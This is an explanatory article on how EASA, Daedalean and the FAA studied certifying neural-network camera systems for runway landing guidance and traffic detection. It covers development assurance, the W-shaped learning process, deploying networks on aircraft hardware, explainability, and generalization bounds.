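# The Daedalean and EASA studies on assuring neural networks for visual landing and traffic detection

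## How aircraft software is approved, and why EASA studied neural networks

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples. Engineers supply many inputs with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its output comes close to those answers. Between 2019 and 2021, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which sets safety rules for civil aviation in the European Union and approves aircraft designs, worked with the Swiss company Daedalean on how such a program could be approved for use in flight. They wrote two reports, both titled *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*. The first, from March 2020, used a camera system that guides an aircraft to a runway as its example. The second, from May 2021, used a camera system that spots other aircraft. Daedalean also did a companion study of the landing system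 for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), using recorded images and test flights.

Before approving aircraft software, regulators require evidence of how its developers specified, wrote and checked it, as well as good test results. Much of the usual development evidence does not exist for a neural network.

### Severity, probability and assurance levels

To begin the approval process, the applicant lists the ways in which each function of the aircraft can fail, known as failure conditions, and grades them by effect. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines the grades for large aeroplanes. A minor failure condition gives the crew slightly more work. A major one significantly reduces safety margins or significantly increases the crew's workload. A hazardous one can overload the crew so much that they cannot be relied on to do their tasks accurately, or it seriously injures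 or kills a small number of other people on board. A catastrophic one kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane.

The more severe the effect of a failure condition, the rarer the condition must be. In a large aeroplane, a catastrophic failure condition may have an average probability of at most about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or once in a billion hours. In addition, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

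The limits are looser for small aeroplanes, and the FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011) explains why. In light single-engine aeroplanes, operational and airframe-related causes had historically led to about one fatal accident in restricted visibility per 10,000 flight hours. Failures of the aeroplane's systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents, or about one per 100,000 flight hours. The FAA then assumed that such an aeroplane has about ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided this rate equally among them, which gives each a limit of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. Heavier aeroplanes, which have fewer fatal accidents, have a stricter limit.

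The same document assigns a design assurance level (DAL) to each combination of severity and aeroplane class. The levels run from A, the strictest, to E, for functions whose failure has no effect on safety. The table gives the limits per flight hour and the levels for the main system that performs a function.

| Failure condition | Light single-engine aeroplane (Class I) | Commuter aeroplane (Class IV) |
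| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | below 10⁻³, level D | below 10⁻³, level D |
| Major | below 10⁻⁴, level C | below 10⁻⁵, level C |
| Hazardous | below 10⁻⁵, level C | below 10⁻⁷, level B |
| Catastrophic | below 10⁻⁶, level C | below 10⁻⁹, level A |

Software needs a lettered level because the failure probability is hard to apply to it. Engineers can count how often hydraulic pumps of a given type wear out and fail, but a program fails because of mistakes that are there from the first day and take effect whenever particular circumstances arise. Testing cannot show that software meets the probability either, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. According to the FAA, regulators and manufacturers therefore turned to development assurance for complex systems. It consists of planned reviews, analyses and tests throughout development, which raise confidence that the developers have found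 and corrected their errors. The level determines how much of this work they must do.

### From a requirement to a line of code

Two industry documents describe the work. ARP4754A covers aircraft and their systems, and DO-178C covers software. European texts cite them together with their European equivalents, ED-79A and ED-12C. Under ARP4754A, engineers start from what the whole aircraft must do and break this down into requirements for systems, then for single items of equipment, then for hardware and software. After building the parts, they check each level against its requirements, working back up to the whole aircraft. A diagram of this process forms a V, with the requirements going down one side and the checks going up the other.

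DO-178C governs the bottom of the V. Developers refine the requirements until a programmer can write code directly from them, and they keep records that trace each requirement to its code and all code back to a requirement. Testers derive their tests from the requirements. At the stricter levels, they also measure how much of the code those tests exercise. Code that no test reaches is a sign of a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that should not be in the program.

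For example, a landing-gear warning may be required to alert the pilot when the aircraft is below 500 feet with the wheels up. The programmer writes a line that compares the height with 500 feet and checks the position of the gear. A reviewer can trace that line to the requirement, and a tester can try 499 and 501 feet, with the gear up and then down. If another line switches the warning off and no requirement calls for it, the reviewer will find it when tracing the code to the requirements.

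Now suppose the requirement is to mark the corners of a runway in a camera image, and a neural network does this. The network is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. If one weight is 0.0137, no engineer chose that value. The training algorithm arrived at it because, given the other weights at the time, it lowered the average error on the training images. The weight is used in the calculation for every image, yet no sentence in any specification corresponds to it. The code that carries out the multiplications is fully traceable, and processing a single photograph runs nearly all of it. Measured coverage is therefore excellent, but it does not show whether the network can find a runway in haze.

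Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, the FAA study, that a network usually has millions of such parameters, which nobody can inspect or understand one by one afterwards. EASA (2020) had already stated in its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* that the behaviour of a learned component lies in its data and training, so that its link to higher-level requirements becomes hard to maintain and the established assurance methods cannot deal with the learned part of a design.

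EASA thought that the European rule on failure conditions could still apply to systems with learned parts, but it lacked a means of compliance, a method that a regulator accepts as sufficient to show that a design meets a requirement. The gap has not closed since. In July 2026, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), a team from the General Electric companies, wrote for the FAA that existing standards may be inadequate for machine learning, and that the FAA and NASA were considering a different basis for approving it (*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*).

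### Learning from examples, and the generalization gap

EASA called the missing method learning assurance. It consists of planned activities to show that a model learned from data will perform as required on data it has not seen. It covers supervised learning, in which every training example comes with its correct answer. Balduzzi and colleagues start from a true function f that assigns the right output to each input, for example the position of the runway to each image. Nobody can write f down well enough by hand, so engineers collect pairs of an input x and its answer y, where y equals f(x) apart from small errors by sensors or by the people who label the images. Training then selects a model f̂ from a large family of candidate functions to fit these pairs well. A metric m measures how far an output is from the right answer.

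Two averages of m matter. The first is the error on n measured examples:

E_in = (1/n) × the sum of m(f̂(x), y) over the n examples.

The second, E_out, is the expected value of m(f̂(x), f(x)) over all the inputs the model may receive, weighted by how likely each is. Engineers can calculate E_in but not E_out, because almost all the inputs E_out covers lie in the future. The difference between the two is the generalization gap.

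Suppose a network estimates from a photograph how many metres an aircraft is to the right of the runway's centreline. For four training photographs, the true values are 0, 2, 3 and 5 metres, and the network gives 0.5, 2, 2.5 and 5. The errors are 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0, so the average error, E_in, is 0.25 metres. On four new photographs, the errors are 1.0, 0.4, 1.6 and 0.6 metres, an average of 0.9. The best available estimate of the gap is 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65 metres, but four photographs are too few to make it reliable.

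A program that stores the four training photographs with their answers and returns zero for any other picture would have no training error, so it would beat the network on that measure. But it has learned nothing about runways, so its average error in service would be the average distance of aircraft from the centreline. This is the extreme case of overfitting, and a network with millions of weights has enough capacity to approach it.

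To catch overfitting, engineers divide their data into three sets. They fit the weights on the training set, then use the validation set to compare candidate networks and settings, returning to training if the results are poor. They keep the test set for the final evaluation. The validation set is unsuitable for that evaluation because a team that tries fifty networks and keeps the best scorer has partly selected for luck. The second joint report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), calls the first report's wording on this step "somewhat misleading" and clarifies that the test set has no part in the cycle of training and validation.

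Even a clean test set can miss a flaw in a network. EASA describes a network that told wolves from dogs with fairly good accuracy by detecting snow in the background. Test photographs from the same collection would have had the same snow in them, so the network would have passed. A small error on test images supports a claim about flight only if those images resemble the ones the camera will capture in flight.

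EASA also distinguished determinism from predictability. Once training is over and the weights are fixed, a network is deterministic, meaning that the same image always gives the same output, but its output for a new image is hard to predict. The joint committee on AI in aviation of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE instead spoke of "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", in a description of its own work that Balduzzi and colleagues quote. EASA's account is more accurate for the networks in these studies, because their weights do not change in service. The FAA study did not cover systems that go on learning in flight, and the roadmap calls them incompatible with current certification.

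### The contracts and the AI Roadmap

When it announced the first joint report, EASA described Daedalean as a Zurich start-up, founded in 2016, that was working towards a fully autonomous autopilot. The two worked under an Innovation Partnership Contract, which EASA uses to support industry projects at the concept stage. Such a contract gives the company access to EASA's technical expertise and safety culture, which helps newcomers most, and lets EASA see early how a technology works and where the rules don't cover it. EASA needed this because its staff do not build AI systems, and the roadmap lists the "knowledge asymmetry with industry" among the problems the agency had to overcome.

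The first project ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and concentrated on generalization and on a W-shaped development process, which adds steps for data and training to the V-shaped process. The second ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and covered moving a network from the training computers to the aircraft's own, explaining its outputs, and assessing the safety of the whole system. The FAA study ran from September 2020 to September 2021. One of its aims was to find out whether the European process could satisfy the intent of the FAA's own certification practice, with general aviation (mostly small private aircraft) as a low-risk place to start. Its report is dated November 2021, and the FAA published it in 2022.

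The European contracts belonged to the first phase of the AI Roadmap, which EASA issued in February 2020. It divides applications into three levels according to the part that people play:

- Level 1 is assistance to a human. An example is a program that sorts the many notices pilots receive before a flight and puts the most critical first.
- Level 2 is collaboration between human and machine. At 2A the human performs a function while the machine monitors, and at 2B they change places. In both cases the human keeps full responsibility.
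- Level 3 is a more autonomous machine, which performs its functions with no human intervention in operation. People remain involved in its design and oversight.

EASA planned to issue guidance for Level 1 in 2021. It expected the first approvals in 2025 and autonomous commercial flight in 2035 at the earliest. In April 2021 it released the Level 1 guidance for consultation, which included Daedalean's landing system as a worked example at Level 1A, the lowest level.

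These levels describe who is in charge, while the design assurance levels describe how much harm a failure could do. A system that only advises the pilot is at Level 1 even if wrong advice close to the ground could be dangerous. The FAA study examined the same landing system both as an aid to a pilot and as part of a fully autonomous aircraft, because the consequences of an error differ.

### What standing the reports have

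Daedalean helped write the rules for assessing its own kind of product, with its own products as the examples. The second joint report has thirteen authors, six from EASA and seven from Daedalean, and Daedalean holds the copyright. The FAA study has sixteen authors, all from Daedalean, and five of them also co-wrote the second joint report. The FAA study shows how the method works in practice, but because of this overlap it is not an independent check on the method.

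The public versions of both joint reports were incomplete. The first report had 135 pages, of which 104 were published. The second had 136, according to EASA (2021), and its public extract had 113, according to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021). The omitted material included an appendix on whether graphics processors, the chips that commonly run neural networks, could meet aviation's hardware rules. EASA (2024) cites confidentiality as the reason for the omission on its page for the report. Daedalean released the appendix in January 2024.

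None of the three reports commits a regulator to anything. In the disclaimer to the second, the parties state that its contents "shall not constitute any binding advice" and create no expectation of any future approval. The FAA attached a notice to its study stating that the findings are the authors' own and are not FAA policy. EASA was more positive in its public announcements. In 2021 it declared that the first project had shown that using neural networks in safety-critical applications was feasible, although its announcement a year earlier had noted that the work rested on "certain assumptions" and a single use case.

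## The two camera systems and the development process proposed for them

Both of Daedalean's systems take images from a camera on the aircraft and output a few numbers, such as the distance to a runway or the position of another aeroplane. Neural networks do only part of the processing. Conventional software, which the established rules already cover, does the rest.

### From a picture to a position on the approach

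In the landing system that Balduzzi and colleagues studied, the camera takes six 12-megapixel pictures a second. A first network searches each picture for a runway, and a tracker follows the runway from one picture to the next. The software then crops the picture to a 128-by-128-pixel image of the runway.

This crop goes to a second network, the runway extractor, which outputs six numbers that describe the runway's geometry in the picture. Ordinary geometry then turns these numbers into the aircraft's position relative to the runway, including its distance, height and how far it is to one side of the centreline.

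The conversion requires the runway's real width, which the system takes from a database because a single picture cannot supply it. Suppose a camera shows an object W metres wide at a distance of d metres as 4,000 × W/d pixels wide. A runway 30 metres wide then covers 60 pixels from 2,000 metres away, but so does a runway 45 metres wide from 3,000 metres. If the database has the wrong width, the calculated distance will be wrong in the same proportion, however accurate the network is. Errors in the width measured in pixels also have a larger effect when the runway is farther away. For the 30-metre runway, an error of one pixel shifts the calculated distance by about 33 metres at 2,000 metres, and by about 130 metres at 4,000 metres, where the runway covers only 30 pixels.

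Position estimates fluctuate from one image to the next, so a standard algorithm called a Kalman filter smooths them. It predicts the aircraft's current position from earlier estimates, then corrects the prediction with the new estimate, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. The system also has a monitor for out-of-distribution inputs, which are images unlike those for which the developers established the system's performance.

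### From a picture to a list of nearby aircraft

The traffic system supplements the collision-avoidance equipment that many aircraft already carry. That equipment relies on other aircraft having compatible devices, while a camera can also detect a glider or drone that transmits nothing.

Cima and colleagues describe a version with one camera on the nose, although they expect a real installation to have several. Each picture measures 4,290 by 2,800 pixels. Conventional software blanks out any part of the aircraft itself that is in view, adjusts the colour values to a standard range and cuts the picture into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. At least 54 tiles are needed to cover it.

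A network processes each tile and draws a box around anything it detects. It gives each box scores for several categories, such as fixed-wing aircraft, rotorcraft, drone and "no object". In one example, the scores are 0.45 for fixed-wing, 0.45 for rotorcraft and 0.1 for no object. An object is very probably there, although its type is uncertain, and its presence matters more than its type for avoiding a collision. The scores add up to 1 and look like probabilities, but engineers have to check that they are calibrated. For example, about 30% of all detections with a score of 0.7 should turn out to be wrong. Modern networks often fail this check and need a correction after training.

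A tracker then links detections across pictures. A new detection starts a tentative track, which the system does not output. If later pictures confirm the object, the system adds the track to its output. Otherwise, the tracker deletes it. If the network misses a confirmed aircraft in a few pictures, the tracker can extrapolate its path. About once a second, the system outputs a list of confirmed tracks, with each object's category, size, relative position and time to collision. It marks each position as measured or extrapolated, and also reports its own health.

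### Why only perception is learned, and who uses the output

Nobody can write rules that pick out a helicopter from millions of colour values, in any light and against any background. Engineers can code the geometry of a runway or the rules for starting and deleting a track by hand, and trace that code to requirements in the usual way. Learned trackers exist, but Cima and colleagues prefer conventional software for everything except perception because it makes the safety analysis easier. The conventional part can still be hard to read. Some modern collision-avoidance programs choose manoeuvres from large tables generated by an optimisation algorithm, and Cima and colleagues compare these tables to neural networks.

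Both systems have two proposed uses, advising the pilot and supplying data to a fully autonomous aircraft. In the advisory version, the traffic system shows its tracks on a cockpit display, using different symbols from those for traffic found by the existing equipment. It also shows a small close-up of each object, so that the pilot can confirm the detection and know what to look for outside. In the autonomous version, the tracks go to the flight computer and no one checks the pictures. The flight computer must therefore respond correctly when the system reports that it is working badly, for instance in poor light.

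The traffic system could stop detecting aircraft without warning while another aircraft is on a collision course. Cima and colleagues class this failure as hazardous if a pilot is also keeping watch, and as catastrophic if the aircraft is autonomous.

### The W-shaped process

EASA called the first joint report's W-shaped process a "key enabler" for certification. The process keeps the top of aviation's V-shaped development process, where engineers set requirements and finally check them, but replaces the single dip below with two. Engineers train and test the network in the first half, then run it on the aircraft's computer and check it again in the second.

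The process has nine steps, which Cima and colleagues set out as follows:

1. Requirements management works as it does for any aircraft system. It produces the requirements for the learned component, such as how accurate it must be and in what conditions.
2. Data management produces the training, validation and test sets. Engineers collect images that match the requirements, and people label them with the right answers. For the landing system, Daedalean used one tool to mark the runways and another to inspect the markings, and added computer-generated images to the real ones.
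3. Learning process management covers the decisions that precede training. Engineers choose the measures of error, the types of network to try, the method of selecting between them, and the computers and software for training.
4. Model training produces a single network. Engineers train candidates, compare them on the validation set, adjust them and repeat until they have the best one they can find.
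5. Learning process verification measures that network on the test set. It must produce an estimate of how well the network will perform on unseen data, together with an account of where it fails. Both go to the safety assessment.
6. Model implementation converts the network into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer.
7. Inference model verification and integration checks the converted network on that computer. It covers running time and memory, as for any software, and also accuracy.
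8. Independent data and learning verification returns to the data. Reviewers confirm that the datasets match the requirements and that the developers used them correctly throughout.
9. Requirements verification checks the finished component against the requirements from the first step, again by the established method.

EASA's slides on the first report list the eighth step only as "data verification". EASA added the check on the learning process in its 2021 guidance. According to Avionics News (2023), the December 2021 version of that guidance requires developers to comply with the W-shaped process.

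The steps define what developers must produce but leave the methods largely open. Balduzzi and colleagues provide one worked example, taking the landing system through all nine steps and comparing them with the objectives of DO-178C. However, Werner (2026) notes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that regulators still give no guidance on which tools and methods satisfy EASA's objectives. Werner sees a particular difficulty at the start of the process, where developers have to translate the conditions in which the whole system will operate into conditions for the learned component, and then into a design for its networks, without losing the link between them.

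### Keeping the test set from the developers

If developers use the test set to choose between networks, luck affects the result just as it does with the validation set. Suppose a team has twenty networks, each of which would misread 10% of runways in service, and tests them all on 1,000 images. Chance alone will typically move each measured error rate about one percentage point from the true rate. If the networks' errors are independent, the lowest of the twenty measured rates will be about 8.2% on average. The team keeps that network and reports its measured rate, but its error rate on new images is still 10%.

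The same thing happens more gradually when developers look at the test images the network got wrong, improve the network and test again. After several rounds, they have fitted the network to the test set by hand. The simplest protection is to withhold the test set from them until they have settled on one network.

Cima and colleagues corrected wording in the first joint report that seemed to put the cycle of training and validation in the fifth step, learning process verification, when it belongs in the fourth. They allow developers to test several networks but want the tests carefully controlled, because careless testing can invalidate any guarantee about unseen data. A statistical guarantee can account for the number of networks a team has compared only if the team has recorded that number.

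### Moving the network to the aircraft's computer

Cima and colleagues distinguish the learning environment, the computers and software engineers use to train a network, from the inference environment, where the network runs in flight. Training needs flexible, powerful machines that can process huge amounts of data and adjust the network's weights. The aircraft's computer must deliver each result on time and meet aviation rules for hardware and software.

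The learning environment is almost impossible to check in the way those rules expect. TensorFlow, a popular free program for building networks, had more than 9,500 source files in C++ alone in April 2021. It relies on drivers whose manufacturers keep the code secret. Many teams also rent their machines from cloud companies and cannot easily confirm what those machines run.

To move a network to another computer, engineers export a description of its operations and weights and rebuild the network from that. The description defines a mathematical function exactly, yet two computers can calculate it differently. One software library may treat the edges of an image differently from another, or give a setting a different default value. Rounding can also change the result. In the usual 32-bit format for numbers with fractions, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the computer works from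 left to right, because the format cannot hold 100,000,001. If it does the subtraction first, the answer is 1. A network adds up many millions of products, and different chips add them in different orders, so their results can differ slightly.

Engineers also change the network on purpose, to make it faster. Quantization replaces numbers that have fractions with whole numbers from a short list, often the 256 values that fit in eight bits. The usual formula is

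Q(x) = round(x/s) − z, with s = (β − α)/(2ⁿ − 1),

where α and β are the ends of the range to cover, n is the number of bits, s is the size of one step, and z shifts the scale so that zero falls in the right place. With eight bits and a range from −1 to 1, s is 2/255, or about 0.0078, and z is 0. A weight of 0.0137 is 1.75 steps, which rounds to 2. When the computer converts this back, the weight has become 0.0157, about 15% more than before. An error of this kind affects almost every weight, and whether the errors cancel out in the final answer depends on the network and the image.

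The network's intermediate values also need a range. The system can calculate a new range for every image, which takes time, or engineers can fix the range beforehand from a sample of images. If they fix it, the conversion depends on the sample, and the range may not suit an image unlike those in it. A better option is to imitate the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it. The network still loses some accuracy, but the loss occurs before the test rather than after it.

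Pruning removes the parts of a network that contribute least. Engineers score the parts, delete those with the lowest scores, train the rest a little more and repeat. Li and colleagues, whose experiment Cima and colleagues summarise, cut about 30% of the calculations from two image-recognition networks in this way. This did not increase either network's error rate on that set of images, which went from 6.75% to 6.60% for one and from 6.96% to 6.94% for the other. A smaller network is also easier to analyse mathematically. But each round of pruning and retraining produces a different network, which makes it harder to trace the final one back to the one engineers originally trained.

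### Why Daedalean avoided graphics processors

A network that detects objects in six 12-megapixel images a second can need about ten trillion operations per second, according to a rough calculation in the second joint report. Daedalean estimated that its own products need two to five trillion per camera. The general-purpose processors that already had evidence for aviation approval were too slow for these networks, though they suited the tracker. Graphics processors were fast enough, and most developers already train networks on them.

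European rules for aircraft electronics expect an applicant to have a chip's documentation and a list of its known faults. In the appendix it released in 2024, Daedalean reports that manufacturers of graphics processors treat much of this information as a trade secret, and that it could not get enough detail even after signing the necessary legal agreements. One family of AMD chips runs about 650 kilobytes of the manufacturer's hidden code, which controls such things as power and the scheduling of work. Manufacturers also sell chips with faulty regions switched off, so two chips with the same name may take different times to do the same task. Chip designs are also replaced every few years, whereas an aircraft stays in service for decades.

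A second set of rules covers processors with several cores (the units that carry out instructions) and assumes that each program stays on the core where it started. A graphics processor, however, constantly distributes work among thousands of small units. Daedalean thought this difference could be addressed because all the units run the same short program on different pieces of the image, which makes their timing easier to predict. It concluded that compliance was "not infeasible" but hard.

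Daedalean chose field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. With these chips, the company can inspect the logic that runs its network, but it must also design and verify that logic. It also needs a special compiler to translate the network into instructions for the chip, and a fault in the compiler could alter the network's output. In the appendix, Daedalean is arguing for its own design choice. The appendix dates from May 2021 and describes the chips and suppliers of that time, so it does not show that graphics processors could never gain approval.

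### Proving that performance survives, or measuring it again

After all these changes, the network in the aircraft is no longer the network that passed the test. Developers can try to prove that the difference is harmless. The strongest proof would show that the original network f̂ and the converted network, which Cima and colleagues write as T f̂, give the same output for every possible image. Rounding alone usually rules this out. A weaker condition is that the outputs never differ by more than a small amount ε:

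m(f̂(x), T f̂(x)) < ε for every image x,

where m is the measure of error. If the original network's average error in service is at most 0.9 metres, and the conversion never shifts an estimate by more than 0.1 metres, then the converted network's average error is at most 1.0 metre. Weaker still, the outputs may be close only on average over the images the aircraft will meet. Even these weaker conditions are difficult to establish when the hardware, the software and some of the weights have all changed. They also carry over a result from the learning environment, whose own calculations nobody can fully vouch for.

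The alternative is to run the converted network on the aircraft's computer, measure its error there on the same datasets, and derive the guarantee from that measurement. This is legitimate because the usual statistical guarantees depend on the measured error, the amount of data and the family of networks from which the model comes, not on how training arrived at the weights. It also eases the problem of qualifying the training software. DO-178C requires developers to qualify a tool, or show that it is reliable, if they use its output without checking it. TensorFlow on rented machines could hardly meet the strictest form of that requirement. Thorough tests of the final network check the software's output, and Cima and colleagues suggest that such tests might relax the requirement.

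Measuring again takes time, because an aircraft's computer processes images only as fast as flight requires. At six images a second, a million test images would take about 46 hours. The guarantee must also apply to the family of quantized or pruned networks, and some families may have no suitable formula. Engineers must still show that the chip carries out the converted network's calculations correctly, apart from small rounding errors.

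Cima and colleagues combine the two approaches. They propose that developers do any quantization or pruning during training, test the result, examine what the conversion changes, and then verify on the aircraft's computer whatever they could not carry over with enough confidence. If the error there differs much from the error in the learning environment, something went wrong in between. The measurement on the aircraft's computer is the more convincing of the two kinds of evidence because it tests the network that will fly. But it uses the same images as before, so it cannot reveal a weakness that those images do not expose.

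### Explanations, and the traffic cone

The second joint report added explainability, which EASA defines as the ability to give people understandable and relevant information on how a system reaches its results. Cima and colleagues argue that the W-shaped process already explains the system as a whole, and even that correct data and learning assurance amount to "a mathematical proof of the correctness of the system". That claim is too strong, because a statistical guarantee only limits how often a network is wrong, provided that the data resemble what it will encounter, and does not explain why the network gives a particular answer. Their search for explanations of single outputs is more convincing, since these can show whether the data did resemble the world.

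Cima and colleagues give an example from Daedalean's own work, in which a network for detecting aircraft mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images included the Robinson R66, a small helicopter whose rotor sits on a tall, tapering mast that looks rather like a cone. If the network had learned to respond to that shape, it could have scored well on every picture of an R66 and still mistaken traffic cones for helicopters. Cima and colleagues offer the resemblance as a likely cause. They write that pictures of the network's internal activity "could have helped" to explain why it kept making this mistake, but they do not report an experiment that established the cause.

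One suitable experiment is to slide a plain rectangle across a picture of a helicopter and record how far the helicopter score falls at each position. This produces a saliency map, which is bright wherever covering the image changed the score a lot. If the score falls sharply only when the rectangle hides the mast, the network depends on the mast. Ribeiro and colleagues used a saliency map to show that the wolf detector responded to snow. For the landing system, Balduzzi and colleagues similarly blurred squares of the runway crop in images from approaches at Brno in the Czech Republic, at Buochs in Switzerland and in Florida.

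Saliency maps can also mislead. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from trained networks with maps from networks whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Some popular methods produced very similar maps for both, so those maps showed features of the picture and nothing about what the network had learned. Engineers who see a bright patch over the helicopter may trust the network more than they should. To prevent this, Cima and colleagues want developers to set requirements before they choose a method, including that the map must change when the network is untrained or the training labels are scrambled.

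Pilots have no time to interpret saliency maps. For them, the best explanation of a detection is the enlarged picture on the display, since anyone can see at once whether it shows an aircraft or a traffic cone. But if the system misses an aircraft, which may be more dangerous than a false detection, the pilot has no picture to check.

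## What statistical theory can guarantee about unseen images

Generalization bounds are limits on the generalization gap derived from statistical learning theory, the mathematics of learning from samples. The first joint report surveyed these bounds for deep neural networks. In the FAA study, Balduzzi and colleagues summarise that survey and apply one kind of bound to the landing network.

### The general bound

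A typical bound has the form

P(E_out − E_in < ε) > 1 − δ.

E_in is the network's average error on the measured images, and E_out is its average error over all the inputs it may receive. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, E_out exceeds E_in by less than the tolerance ε.

The probability comes from the random collection of the data. Suppose a thousand teams each gather images at random from the same operation and measure the same network on their own set. If δ is 0.01, at most about ten teams should get a set so easy that the true error exceeds their measured error by ε or more, and those teams cannot tell this from their own data.

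δ is the probability that the bound does not hold, not the probability of a failure in flight. If the error is 1 when the network misreads a runway and 0 when it does not, the averages are error rates. With ε at 0.01 and δ at one in a million, a network that misreads 2% of the test images will almost certainly misread fewer than 3% of images in service, but a rate close to 3% would still mean many misread runways.

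The bound also concerns an average over the whole domain. A network with an average error of 0.9 metres may be wrong by 0.5 metres on 99% of images and by 40.5 metres on the other 1%. If that 1% all comes from one runway at sunset, the network will be wrong by 40.5 metres on every sunset approach there, and the bound will still be true. Engineers can choose a metric that counts only large errors, but the bound then limits how often they occur on average, not the error on any particular image.

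### Bounds from the complexity of the network

Balduzzi and colleagues sort the bounds into two families. One is based on the complexity of the model and usually needs no data beyond the training set. The other is based on the model's results on data not used in training.

The classical measure of a model family's complexity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For example, a straight line can divide a sheet of paper into a red side and a blue side. Three points at the corners of a triangle can be coloured in eight ways, and some line fits each colouring. Any four points have a colouring that no line fits. For a square, one such colouring has two opposite corners red and the other two blue. The VC dimension of straight lines is therefore 3. If a family can fit any labels on the training data, a good fit is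 no evidence that the model has learned anything.

Cima and colleagues give the usual form of the bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

gap ≤ √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n],

where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of training images. For a common type of network with W weights and L layers, Bartlett and colleagues proved that d grows no faster than W × L × ln W, apart from a constant factor. For a million weights and 20 layers, that expression comes to about 276 million.

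The bound would be useless even if d were much smaller. With a d of one million, a million training images would give a gap of 0.83, so a network with no training errors would be guaranteed only an error rate of at most 83% on unseen images. Statisticians call such a bound vacuous because it is true but excludes almost nothing. Reducing the gap to 0.01 would take about 124 billion images, or some 650 years of recording at six images a second.

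Lecture slides from the University of Washington point out another weakness, which more data would not fix. Two networks with the same architecture have the same VC dimension, even if one has learned the right labels and the other has memorised random ones, so the bound gives both the same gap. In practice, the first does well on new images, while the second does no better than chance. Large networks often have more weights than training examples and still generalize well, so a useful bound has to depend on something other than what the network could have learned.

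### Compression and PAC-Bayes

Compression bounds use the length of the network's description. Suppose engineers choose a network from a list of k candidates that they fixed before seeing any data. The chance that the data flatter at least one candidate is at most k times the chance for a single one. For error rates, this leads to

gap ≤ √[(ln k + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)].

If the engineers can describe each candidate in b bits, then k is at most 2ᵇ. A million weights of 32 bits each make 32 million bits, and with a million images the gap is 3.3, which is too large to guarantee anything. But if 240 bits are enough to describe each candidate, 20,000 images give a gap of about 0.065 for δ = 0.01. A network that stays accurate after heavy compression was simpler than its number of weights suggested.

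PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") apply to a whole cloud of networks. Engineers choose a probability distribution P over the weights before they see the data, and a second distribution Q after training, for example by adding random noise to the trained weights. For error rates, the average gap over Q is at most

√[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)],

where KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from P. If the network still works with a lot of noise in its weights, Q can be broad and the penalty small.

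Both methods have a drawback for certification, since they usually give a guarantee for the compressed or noisy network rather than the original. Compression is less of a problem if the compressed network is the one used in flight.

When EASA and Daedalean began their work, these bounds were still weak. Balduzzi and colleagues cite a result by Zhou and colleagues on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The network classified 65% of the validation images correctly, but the bound guaranteed an accuracy of only a little over 5%. In *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, Kaindl and Kramer (2020) proposed using generalization bounds directly in a system's hazard analysis. They acknowledged that their intended compression bound was still orders of magnitude away from the measured error.

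### How far the bounds had come by 2026

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, extend a guarantee from a simple network to a complicated one. They train a simpler surrogate that has a good error bound, then count how often the two networks give different answers on images without labels. If the surrogate is wrong at most 20% of the time and the networks disagree at most 15% of the time, the complicated network is wrong at most 35% of the time.

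They tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Their network misclassified 5.8% of the test images. The table shows the error rates they could guarantee with 99% confidence.

| Basis of the guarantee | Guaranteed error rate |
| --- | --- |
| Size of the weights | 3.8 × 10²¹ % |
| Division of the input space into regions | 90.6% |
| Surrogate with a compression bound | 35.1% |
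| Surrogate with a PAC-Bayes bound | 28.1% |
| Surrogate tested on held-out images | 17.4% |

The first two methods were already available for unmodified networks. Neither gives a useful bound here, since random guessing among ten categories is wrong 90% of the time. The surrogates have far better bounds, and the best of these is computed from held-out images. Applying the simplest held-out bound directly to the original network, with the 10,000 labelled images in the standard CIFAR-10 test set, gives an error bound of about 7.4% at the same confidence.

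Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, came closer to the measured error by ignoring the weights. A network turns each image into a list of numbers just before its final layer. They classified an image by finding the images with the most similar lists and taking the majority label. They then added up limits on three quantities: how often this simple classifier is wrong, how often it disagrees with the network, and how often the network disagrees with a version trained on part of the data. On CIFAR-10, the total was within 8 percentage points of the test error for one network, and another network had a guaranteed error of at most 12.4%.

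On ImageNet, the simple classifier used the output of a network that other researchers had already trained. Its measured error was 20.9% and its guaranteed error was 23.1%. This is much better than the result of Zhou and colleagues, but the guarantee covers only the simple classifier, not a complete network. The guarantee also comes from held-out images, so in practice it belongs to the other family of bounds. On CIFAR-10, the method used the 10,000 standard test images without their labels. A direct test on the same images with their labels would leave a gap of about 1.2 points between measured and guaranteed error, at the same 95% confidence.

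Progress on language models was more modest. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small, compared with 15.62 for random guessing (lower is better). With 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000, the bound rose to 20.11, which is vacuous because it is worse than random guessing.

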